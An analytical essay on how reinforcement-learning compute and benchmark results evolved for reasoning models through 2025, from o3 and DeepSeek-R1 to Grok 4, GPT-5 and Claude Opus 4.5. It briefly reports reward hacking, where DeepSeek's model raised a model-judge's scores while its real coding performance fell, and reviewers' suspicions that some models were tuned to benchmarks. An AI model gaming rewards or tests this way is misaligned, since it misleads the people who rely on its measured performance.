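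This put o3 between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the frontier was at most about 1,000 times higher. Josh You assumed that RL compute would keep growing tenfold every three to five months, while total training compute grew about fourfold a year. At those rates, RL compute would catch up "perhaps within a year". Its growth would then slow to fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models "may slow down" too.

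### The arithmetic of catching up

The time to catch up depends on the gap and on the difference between the two growth rates:

months = log₁₀(gap) / (1/m − 0.05)

Here m is the number of months RL compute takes to grow tenfold. The frontier grows fourfold per year, which is about 0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and dividing by 12 gives the monthly rate of 0.05. With a gap of 100 and m = 4, the result is 2 / 0.20, or 10 months. If the frontier did not grow, the result would be 8 months.

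| Months per tenfold increase in RL compute | Gap of 100, from May 2025 | Gap of 1,000, from May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 months (December 2025) | 11 months (April 2026) |
| 4 | 10 months (March 2026) | 15 months (August 2026) |
| 5 | 13 months (June 2026) | 20 months (January 2027) |
| 7 | 22 months (March 2027) | 32 months (January 2028) |

"Within a year" is about right for a 100-fold gap, but for a 1,000-fold gap it holds only at the fastest of the forecast's three rates. The table includes the last row because the forecast took its growth rate from a single pair of models, o1 and o3. Josh You counted four months between them, but users got access to them seven months apart. If seven months was the real pace, RL compute would not have caught up until 2027 or 2028.

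The error in the R1 estimate matters less than one might expect. Suppose o1 used as much RL compute as R1-Zero, and o3 ten times as much. With Erdil's 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, o3 would have been only about 16 times below a frontier of 10²⁶ and would have caught up in six months. In chip time, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at V3's efficiency would take almost 90 million GPU-hours. Ten times R1-Zero's 101,000 is about a million, which makes the gap about 90 and the time to catch up just under ten months. That is still within a year. (o1 was probably a larger model than R1, as Josh You noted from its higher running costs, and in that case the gap was smaller.)

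If each tenfold increase in RL compute kept adding the same number of points, the yearly gain from RL compute would fall by four fifths once RL caught up. Outsiders can't easily grade the forecast, because most developers keep their compute figures secret and any outcome is compatible with saying that progress "may" slow. But unlike most predictions of early 2025, the forecast included a reason for expecting a slowdown and a rough time for it.

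### Problems, experiments and better methods

Josh You worried mainly that developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips. For a sense of scale, DeepSeek's training data had 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 software bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct.

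R1-Zero's run went through its problems 1.6 times. A run with a hundred times as many rounds would have gone through the same problems 160 times. Long before that, the model would have been getting many of them right on every attempt, and it learns nothing from problems it always gets right. Some repetition does work. Khatri and colleagues later increased RL compute by going through the same set of roughly 53,000 mathematics problems several times, and their models kept improving on 1,000 held-out problems.

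In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced on 16 January, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was to generate training data for its successor. A developer could take a session in which o1 eventually found the right answer, cut out the dead ends, and train the next model on the clean version. DeepSeek did something similar in R1's third stage, and the AIME score rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, although that stage also added other kinds of data. Reusing solutions makes better use of the problems a developer already has, but it doesn't produce the harder problems with known answers that a stronger model needs.

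Research costs could also bring the limit forward. Developers run many experiments to choose problems, rewards and algorithms, and published figures for a training run usually exclude them. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure, for instance, excludes its preparatory work on a smaller model. If experiments use four times as much compute as the final run and come out of the same budget, the final run can use only a fifth of that budget. At a tenfold increase every four months, the developer would then reach the limit about three months sooner.

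Better algorithms and data could offset these limits. Josh You also gave weight to the confidence of OpenAI's researchers and Amodei, who knew how the next models were turning out. He concluded that o3 was very likely not at the ceiling "in either scale or capabilities", though he thought developers probably couldn't scale RL by many more orders of magnitude.

### Expectations outside mathematics and code

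Matthew Barnett had written a more optimistic essay for Epoch AI earlier in 2025. He reasoned that if DeepSeek had achieved so much with about $1 million of RL, developers who often spent tens of millions on pretraining had plenty of room to do more. R1 actually cost less, which strengthens this part of his argument.

Barnett expected AI to become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks", his term for tasks where the pretraining data contains a lot of relevant information and a program or another model can easily check solutions. He compared mathematics in 2025 with Go shortly before 2016, when DeepMind scaled up compute quickly and its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol sooner than most forecasters had expected. The comparison suits theorem proving, because a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid much as the rules of Go determine who has won. It gives little reason to expect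 similar progress in work where results can't be checked this way.

Barnett thought most economically valuable tasks fell outside his definition, and he predicted that reliable computer-use agents would arrive significantly later than strong reasoning models. He also doubted that reasoning models would automate all of AI research within a few years, because much of it depends on experiments.

Sceptics gave more weight to the same limitation. *o1 a technical primer* noted that o1 had improved a lot in fields with definite answers but stagnated in creative writing. A commenter in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, thought the potential of o1 and R1 was "plausibly constrained for now" by how well developers could build checkers, which mostly worked for "toy technical problems". If so, more RL compute would keep raising scores in mathematics and code while other abilities levelled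 off.

DeepSeek's own measurements offer some support. During R1's second stage, when the model trained mainly on checkable problems, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. Both scores rose sharply in the fourth stage, when DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness directly. But those rewards came from a model trained on another AI's preferences, which DeepSeek had collected using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the ArenaHard gain may partly reflect training for the test.

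DeepSeek found that replacing the checker with a model that judges answers worked only briefly. As training continued, the rewards kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. The model had learned to get higher scores from the judge without getting better at the tasks, a failure known as reward hacking, so DeepSeek used such rewards for only 400 rounds. It described scaling RL on tasks without a reliable checker as "an open challenge".

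DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering tasks because the unit tests that can check a bug fix take a long time to run. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary chat version of V3. This was a small gain compared with the one on AIME, where V3 had scored 39.2%. DeepSeek expected to do better once it could run the tests in parallel with training. R1's low score was weak evidence for a plateau, since DeepSeek had done so little RL on these tasks.

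OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, was already one hint that RL might transfer further than the sceptics expected. It ran on a version of o3, and The Decoder took it as a sign of some flexibility. But OpenAI had trained that version specifically for the task. Its success showed that developers could extend RL to new kinds of work, but gave much less evidence about whether training on mathematics alone would improve that work.

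## Grok 4 and its tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two months earlier, Josh You had forecast that RL compute would catch up with total training compute "perhaps within a year". xAI claimed to have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so it may already have reached that point.

xAI wrote in its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It said new infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times as compute-efficient. It had also collected checkable problems from many more fields, whereas the RL for its previous model, Grok 3, had used mainly mathematics and code. xAI reported that performance rose smoothly throughout the run.

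During the launch livestream, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and the same amount for pretraining as Grok 3. The vertical axis had no labels. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, warned readers not to treat the chart as precise (Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*).

### Three versions of the tenfold claim

Most reports of the launch mentioned a tenfold increase, but they disagreed about what had increased.

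The Information reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. On stage, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed that Grok 4 had used ten times more RL compute than any rival model, according to *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025). Musk said that xAI had increased training as a whole by an order of magnitude with each generation, so that Grok 4 had 100 times as much as Grok 2.

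Musk's version doesn't fit xAI's chart. Suppose Grok 2's training took 1 unit of compute and Grok 3's pretraining took 10. If Grok 4 had the same pretraining and an equal amount of RL, its total was 20 times Grok 2's. Another speaker explained moments later that the first tenfold increase was in pretraining and the second was in RL, according to a machine transcript of the livestream, Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). The two increases therefore shouldn't be multiplied.

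Ba's version could be true, but xAI had no obvious way of knowing. OpenAI hadn't disclosed o3's RL compute, and Josh You's estimate of it was as wide as 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The announcement best supports reading the tenfold increase as relative to Grok 3. xAI wrote of "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". It didn't say by whom, but the preceding paragraph is about Grok 3's reasoning mode. Together with the chart, this reading implies that Grok 3's RL stage used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. xAI gave no absolute figure for either stage.

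### Equal chip time and equal FLOP

xAI also didn't explain whether "compute" on its chart meant chip time or FLOP. It probably meant chip time, since that is what a company has to divide between the two stages, and the difference is large.

As with R1-Zero, the chips probably did much less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining, because in RL they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Developers can run many attempts at once so that each fetch serves all of them, but the chips' memory limits how many can run together.

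Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and RL 5 to 20%. Their appendix uses an even lower range for RL, 1 to 10%. These are assumptions about two Chinese companies, not measurements of Colossus, but they give an idea of the gap. If pretraining ran at 25% and RL at 10%, equal chip time would mean that RL did 40% as much arithmetic. With RL at 3%, it would be 12%. xAI's prices point the same way. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, customers paid $3 per million tokens that Grok 4 read and $15 per million that it wrote. (Prices also depend on what customers will pay.)

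Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million. The estimate relies largely on xAI's statements, which Epoch warns are "often vague". Epoch separately estimates total training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip-hours and compute figures are hard to reconcile because they imply that the chips averaged 57% of their maximum speed at 16-bit precision, well above Denain and Wu's range even for pretraining. Either one of the estimates is inaccurate or xAI used faster, less precise arithmetic for much of the work.

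If half of Grok 4's chip hours went to RL, the RL stage took 123 million hours, about 1,200 times as many as R1-Zero's, and cost roughly $245 million. Using all 200,000 GPUs, xAI could have finished it in 26 days. In January, Amodei had said that developers were rushing to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. By this estimate, xAI reached that level less than six months later.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without help

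xAI gave most attention to Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% when it could run code and search the web, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. A version called Grok 4 Heavy, which has several copies of the model work on a problem and compare notes, scored 44.4%. The 50.7% that xAI advertised for Heavy is from the questions that have no images.

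Musk said that Grok 4 Heavy used roughly ten times as much inference compute as Grok 4. Heavy scored 5.8 points higher on the full Humanity's Last Exam, close to what o3 gained on ARC-AGI-1 per tenfold increase in inference compute.

o3 scored 21% without tools, according to The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model*, and 24.9% with them. Grok 4's lead was therefore 4.4 points without tools and 13.7 with them. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured 24% for Grok 4 without tools, so xAI's lowest score held up reasonably well.

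xAI trained Grok 4 to use tools during RL, so the benefit of tools can't be attributed entirely to inference. Grok 3 also had tools but wasn't trained to use them, and an xAI speaker called it much weaker and unreliable at using them. Tools added 13.2 points to Grok 4's score and 3.9 to o3's. Some of that difference may come from better RL and some from better search, since the exam had been out for six months and a web search might turn up an answer.

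### The other tests

Grok 4's most impressive result came from ARC Prize's test of it on ARC-AGI-2. xAI gave the score as 15.9%, nearly double the previous best, Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports a cost of $2 to $4 per task. The record was later broken, but in July the released version of o3 had scored only 2.9%.

| Test | Grok 4 | o3 | Who measured Grok 4 |
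| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.4% | 21% | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 38.6% | 24.9% | xAI |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.7% (December 2024 version) | xAI |
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 68% | 53% at medium effort | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 16% | 2.9% at medium effort | ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 12% and 14% in two runs | about 10% | Epoch AI |
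| Time horizon at 50% success | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 32 min | METR |

The GPQA Diamond scores are effectively tied, because one question is worth half a point. Grok 4 Heavy reached 88.9% by running several copies of the model in parallel, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records*.

xAI also reported a perfect score for Heavy on the 2025 AIME. This means less than it seems to, because xAI's best AIME scores came from letting the model write Python programs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a review that xAI paid for but did not control, objected that the contest's problems are meant for solving by hand. One of them asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count them. Without one, Grok 4 got the right answer in 2 of 100 attempts.

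Grok 4 scored 88%, without Python, on a combination of three contests at about AIME level. The previous best was 85%, shared by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Grok 4 mostly succeeded by carrying out longer calculations than earlier models could. For example, it was the first model to solve a problem about random lines through a hexagon. The problem has an elegant solution using triangles and rectangles, but Grok 4 set up coordinates and worked out a quadruple integral.

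Grok 4 did much worse at proofs. MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics contests, had graders mark its answers to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without knowing which model wrote them. Grok 4 scored 12%, or 21% with a prompt that xAI had used in training, and never earned more than 3 of the 7 points for a problem. Many of its answers gave only a final result with no argument, as one would expect from RL that rewards correct final answers. Epoch AI likewise thought that language models in general were probably weak at harder proofs because proofs in ordinary language are not easy to verify, which makes it less clear how to use RL on them. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 61.9% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, but xAI graded those proofs itself.

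FrontierMath was a fairer test than the contests, because its problems were private and left plenty of room for improvement. Grok 4 beat every model that Epoch AI had tested except o4-mini, and solved six problems that none of the others had. It solved one of the 48 problems in Tier 4. A limit of 100,000 tokens per problem may have lowered its scores somewhat.

Grok 4 also improved modestly on METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Grok 4's 50% horizon was about a fifth longer than o3's, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform*. At 80% success, however, o3 and Claude Opus 4 still held the record, at 20 minutes, so Grok 4 was less dependable than o3 on short tasks.

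### How reviewers judged it

Lambert called Grok 4 "an o3 class model". He found it very similar to o3 in how it searched the web for almost everything, and concluded that technical leads did not last long among the top developers. He thought its benchmark records were extremely impressive, comparable only to those of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But he didn't find it especially nice to use, and thought it was "a bit benchmaxxed", meaning xAI had tuned it too much for tests.

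The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged Grok 4 okay but not great, and called the benchmarks misleading. He thought xAI had aimed its RL at problems that resembled exam questions, though he didn't quite consider this cheating. For most practical purposes, he thought o3 was better.

Ordinary users seem to have agreed. On Yupp, a site where people compare models' answers to their own questions, Grok 4 ranked 66th, below Grok 3. Yupp blamed Grok 4's slowness, though the even slower GPT-4.5 had the site's highest score. Users' preference for Grok 3 is hard to explain if RL on checkable problems had made Grok 4 better at everything.

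Musk said that Grok 4 was better than PhD level in every academic subject. He expected Grok to discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026 at the latest, and almost certainly new physics within two years. He gave deadlines but didn't say what would count as a discovery or how much human help he would allow.

### A modest gain from ten times the RL

Epoch AI's reviewer noted that xAI had used far more RL than before and got a "clear—but incremental" step forward. He took this as a sign that scaling up current RL methods would not immediately produce a system that could do a mathematician's job. That seems right, but the stronger conclusion that RL gives poor returns may not follow, even though xAI used ten times as much and the model was barely better than o3.

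The main problem with this inference is that it uses o3 as the baseline. Measuring the effect of ten times the RL would require comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3 at the same number of tokens per answer. If xAI began well behind OpenAI and caught up, the gain may have been large. The best public evidence is xAI's account of the training run, in which the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from single digits to about 25% without tools, a gain of at least 15 points. But xAI didn't say whether the run started from Grok 3's finished reasoning mode or from a model with no RL at all. METR's time horizons can't provide the comparison either, because its log of added models doesn't include Grok 3.

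The size of the increase is also uncertain because xAI never said whether its factor of ten included the sixfold gain in RL efficiency. If xAI used ten times the chip time and each hour was six times as productive, the effective increase was sixtyfold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. A 16-point gain would then be about 9 points per tenfold increase, not 16. If the factor of ten already included the efficiency gain, chip time rose only 1.7-fold. The wording of the announcement suggests that the factor of ten refers to chip time.

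Besides increasing the amount of RL, xAI added tools and problems from many new fields, so mathematics presumably got much less than ten times as much RL as before. Epoch AI tested only mathematics, so it could not have seen most of the benefit in other subjects.

Saturated tests explain some of the small gains. Moving from 85% to 88% removes a fifth of the errors, and all but 4 of the 105 contest problems had been solved by at least one model. But saturation can't explain Grok 4's fairly small leads over o3 on FrontierMath and METR's time horizon, because both left plenty of room for improvement.

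The supply of problems may matter more. An xAI speaker said at the launch that RL needs problems that are both hard and reliably checkable, and that these become scarcer as the model gets smarter. Musk added that the company was running out of test questions. Some of the extra compute may have gone into problems from which the model had little left to learn. In that case, the low return would be due to xAI's problem set rather than to RL in general, though a developer that can't find better problems would face the same limit.

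One release from one developer can't distinguish between these explanations. Lambert rightly dismissed the idea that the launch chart showed RL "saturating already". He also saw no sign that developers were near the top of the RL curve. Grok 4 is only weak evidence for that, because its smoothly rising scores come from xAI alone and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL could still have been shrinking.

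Grok 4 is evidence against the expectation that the next developer to multiply its RL compute by ten would produce another jump like the one from o1 to o3. xAI said it had made such an increase, but most reviewers rated the resulting model about equal to o3. Further increases would also be more expensive. RL already took as much chip time as pretraining, so another tenfold increase would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Toby Ord later made this cost central to his argument about RL's returns.

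## GPT-5, Gemini and Claude in the second half of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four weeks after Grok 4. People expected much of it, largely because of its name. Each whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described an earlier expectation that the model would "feel as big a jump as GPT-3 to GPT-4".

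OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but reviewers were less enthusiastic. Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that the testers he trusted most found it "meh" and that the consensus view was of an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed little difference in mathematical work. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* noted that rival models did better on independent tests of abstract reasoning, and Grok 4 stayed ahead on ARC-AGI-2.

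Some people responded by pushing back their forecasts for advanced AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post argued against that, but it also described GPT-5 as no big step up from GPT-4. That description is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which are 125.8 for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 150.0 for GPT-5. But OpenAI had already released most of that improvement by April 2025, when o3 reached 147.1, so only people who had skipped o1 and o3 saw a large jump.

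### GPT-5's gains over o3

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares the two models at high reasoning effort. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Change in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, no tools | 88.9% | 94.6% | 51% fewer |
| FrontierMath, with Python | 15.8% | 26.3% | 12% fewer |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 83.3% | 85.7% | 14% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 20.2% | 24.8% | 6% fewer |
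| SWE-bench Verified, 477 of 500 problems | 69.1% | 74.9% | 19% fewer |
| τ2-bench, telecom | 58.2% | 96.7% | 92% fewer |
| τ2-bench, airline | 64.8% | 62.6% | 6% more |

τ2-bench tests customer service: the model has to solve a customer's problem using software tools. GPT-5 made almost no errors on the telecom tasks and did slightly worse than o3 on the airline ones, which is a strange result if the model had simply become more intelligent. It fits Altman's remark in February that a model trained with RL improves only in certain dimensions.

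With access to Python, GPT-5 scored slightly above the 25% on FrontierMath that OpenAI had claimed for o3 the previous December. Unlike the version of o3 behind that claim, GPT-5 was available to customers. Test conditions still affected scores a lot. OpenAI reported 15.8% for o3, well above the roughly 10% that Epoch AI had measured in the spring.

When testing GPT-5, OpenAI left out 23 SWE-bench problems that it could not run reliably. If GPT-5 had failed all of them, it would have scored 71.5%, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5%, may depend on leaving them out. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a prompt that stressed checking its solutions, and said the same prompt had not helped o3.

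OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 with 50 to 80% fewer output tokens, so longer answers probably don't explain the gains. GPT-5 was also more reliable than o3 in ways that the usual reasoning tests don't measure. On FActScore, a test of factual accuracy in open-ended answers, 2.8% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 23.5% of o3's.

### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was probably the first whole-numbered GPT to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and nearly six times as much, 3.8 × 10²⁶, for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure "speculative" but considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

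GPT-4.5, which relied on a very large pretraining run, scored only 137.6 on the ECI, below o1. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and had seen this as "a big disaster".

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the low cost of scaling up post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include RL. Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling post-training adds $4 million, while tripling pretraining adds $400 million. Epoch judged that with the new methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It estimated that a developer could cut pretraining to $20 million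 and still match the original model's performance.

Epoch's estimate of a tenfold saving is rough, because it is based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. It covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same RL to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. RL requires many experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and training problems that take time to design and collect. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

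The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 make training compute look like a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores 2.9 points lower on the ECI. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute can't be calculated from this comparison, because OpenAI gave no RL figure for GPT-5. Nor did it give a multiple of an earlier model's RL compute, as it had for o3 in April. If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-5's RL stage can't have used more than the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP total, but it could have used far less.

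Epoch used the same analysis to update Josh You's May forecast of when RL compute would stop growing so fast. In September, it wrote that the current growth rate probably couldn't last "for much more than a year", which moved the expected slowdown from about May 2026 to autumn 2026 or a little later. It expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after that, and the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

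### Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

Anthropic improved its Claude models in smaller, more frequent steps. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, scores 143.1 on the ECI. Anthropic then released Opus 4.1 on 5 August (144.3), the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September (146.9), and Opus 4.5 on 24 November (149.6). None of the four models held the ECI record.

Google took the record on 18 November when it released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.4. OpenAI regained it on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.7, compared with 153.8 for the ordinary version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had introduced the "pro" label with GPT-5, for a version that uses extra inference compute to run several lines of reasoning in parallel. When OpenAI compared the two GPT-5 versions on over 1,000 practical questions, outside experts preferred the pro answer 67.8% of the time.

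Epoch AI lists no training-compute estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. In September, Google partly described the RL methods behind a system built on an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, credited "novel reinforcement learning techniques" and advances in pretraining and parallel reasoning. During RL, Google had trained the model on some of the hardest programming problems available and had it learn from the results of its code. The post gives no compute figures. Outsiders learned less about the scale of RL in these later models than they had from xAI's vague claim about Grok 4. The releases of late 2025 can therefore test predictions about yearly progress, but not about the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute.

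### The pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval | Rise | Points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.9 | 132.4–141.8 | | |
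| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.4–153.0 | 11.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 | 2.9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 | 4.7 | 14 |

Progress seems to halve after o3 and then partly recover. But the last two steps each cover only about four months, so an error of one point in either score changes the yearly rate by about three points. The intervals for o3 and GPT-5 also overlap over more than half their length. (Some of the uncertainty is probably common to all models, in which case Epoch knows the differences better than the intervals suggest.)

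Epoch AI also revises the scores as it adds results. In another edition of its table, GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152 and GPT-5 is still at 150. With those scores, the rate of improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro would fall to between 6 and 9 points a year, and the recovery would disappear.

The choice of models matters as much. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses extra inference compute, gives 14 points a year, while comparing it with the ordinary GPT-5.2 gives 11. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored 149.8, marginally below GPT-5. The scores of OpenAI's main models therefore did not rise for three months, then rose almost four points in four weeks (equivalent to about 50 points a year), and neither rate would have been useful for a forecast.

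The average gain over the 15 months from o1-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro is about 15 points a year. This is a much better guide to the pace than any single step, though it depends somewhat on the starting point, since o1-preview came at the beginning of the rapid early growth in RL.

### METR's time horizons

METR's figures appear to show faster progress. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results with the older estimates.

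| Model | Released | 50% time horizon, in minutes | Interval | Older estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 | 86 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 289 |

The horizon grew 2.6-fold in the seven months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 158 days. That is slower than METR's fitted trend since 2024, which doubles every 89 days, but faster than its trend since 2019, which doubles every 196 days. The data are too imprecise to confirm either difference. If o3's figure is exact, the interval around Opus 4.5's horizon allows a doubling time of anywhere from 3 to 15 months.

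The January revision also changed which model looked like the bigger advance. On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 47% longer than o3's, and Opus 4.5's was more than double GPT-5's. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 77% longer than o3's, and Opus 4.5's was 50% longer than GPT-5's.

METR had increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because the strongest models could already do most of the shorter ones. But it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest. Those estimates matter more for the strongest models, because telling those models apart depends on the long tasks.

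### Why GPT-5 looks slow on one measure and fast on the other

From o3 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 2.9 points, or about 2%, while the time horizon grew by 77%. Much of this difference comes from the scales, because steady progress doubles the time horizon at regular intervals but adds points to the ECI at a constant rate.

Converting one measure to the other removes most of the disagreement. From the March 2023 GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, almost six doublings, while the ECI rose by 24 points, or about 4 points per doubling. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew by 0.8 of a doubling, which should correspond to a rise of 3.3 ECI points, and the actual rise was 2.9. Both measures therefore show an improvement of about the same size, and neither supports calling GPT-5 a leap or a failure.

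The two measures differ on which developer is ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon 50% longer than GPT-5's but an ECI score 0.4 points lower. The difference is even clearer for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its June 2025 version scores 146.2 on the ECI, just below o3, but tdko reported that METR measured its horizon at only 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3 at the time. METR tests a narrower range of work than the ECI, so a developer that concentrates on long programming tasks will do better on METR's measure.

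Within Anthropic's series, the two measures agree well. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 1.7 doublings and the ECI rose by 6.5 points, again about 4 points per doubling. Claude models seem to have consistently done better on METR's tasks than their ECI scores would suggest, but they did not improve much faster on METR's tasks than on the ECI. Comparing models from different developers is therefore a risky way to measure the pace of progress. The record horizon passed from an OpenAI model in August to an Anthropic model in November, so someone who followed only the record would have counted part of the difference in the developers' specialities as progress.

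### Gold medals in mathematics

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) notes that neither used tools, so they could not run programs to check their steps. Grok 4, a publicly available model, had earned only 12% on the same problems in MathArena's test.

The olympiad medals exceeded what many people expected from RL on checkable answers. Matthew Barnett had limited his forecast of rapid progress to tasks with easily checked solutions, and Epoch AI had thought language models were probably weak at harder proofs in ordinary language, like those olympiad contestants write. The medals show that models could reach this level even though such proofs are hard to check, but not how the two companies overcame that difficulty or how much inference compute they used.

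About one in twelve contestants at this olympiad wins a gold medal, so a model can reach that standard without beating the best students. Models would have to do much better to meet Epoch AI's forecast about outdoing top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027.

### Whether an AI became the number one programmer

In February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's internal model ranked around 50th among competitive programmers and would "maybe" reach number one by the end of the year. OpenAI came close in July, when its system finished second to a person competing as Psyho in a ten-hour contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals (Roth, 2025, *OpenAI's Internal Model Almost Wins World Coding Competition*). The contest was in heuristic programming, where problems have no known perfect answer and entries are scored on the quality of their solutions. It had only 12 human finalists, all of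 whom had qualified through a year-long ranking.

OpenAI did better at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). At the contest's world finals in Baku on 4 September, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and only completely correct solutions counted. OpenAI's system solved all 12. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to CPHOF, a site that records contest results.

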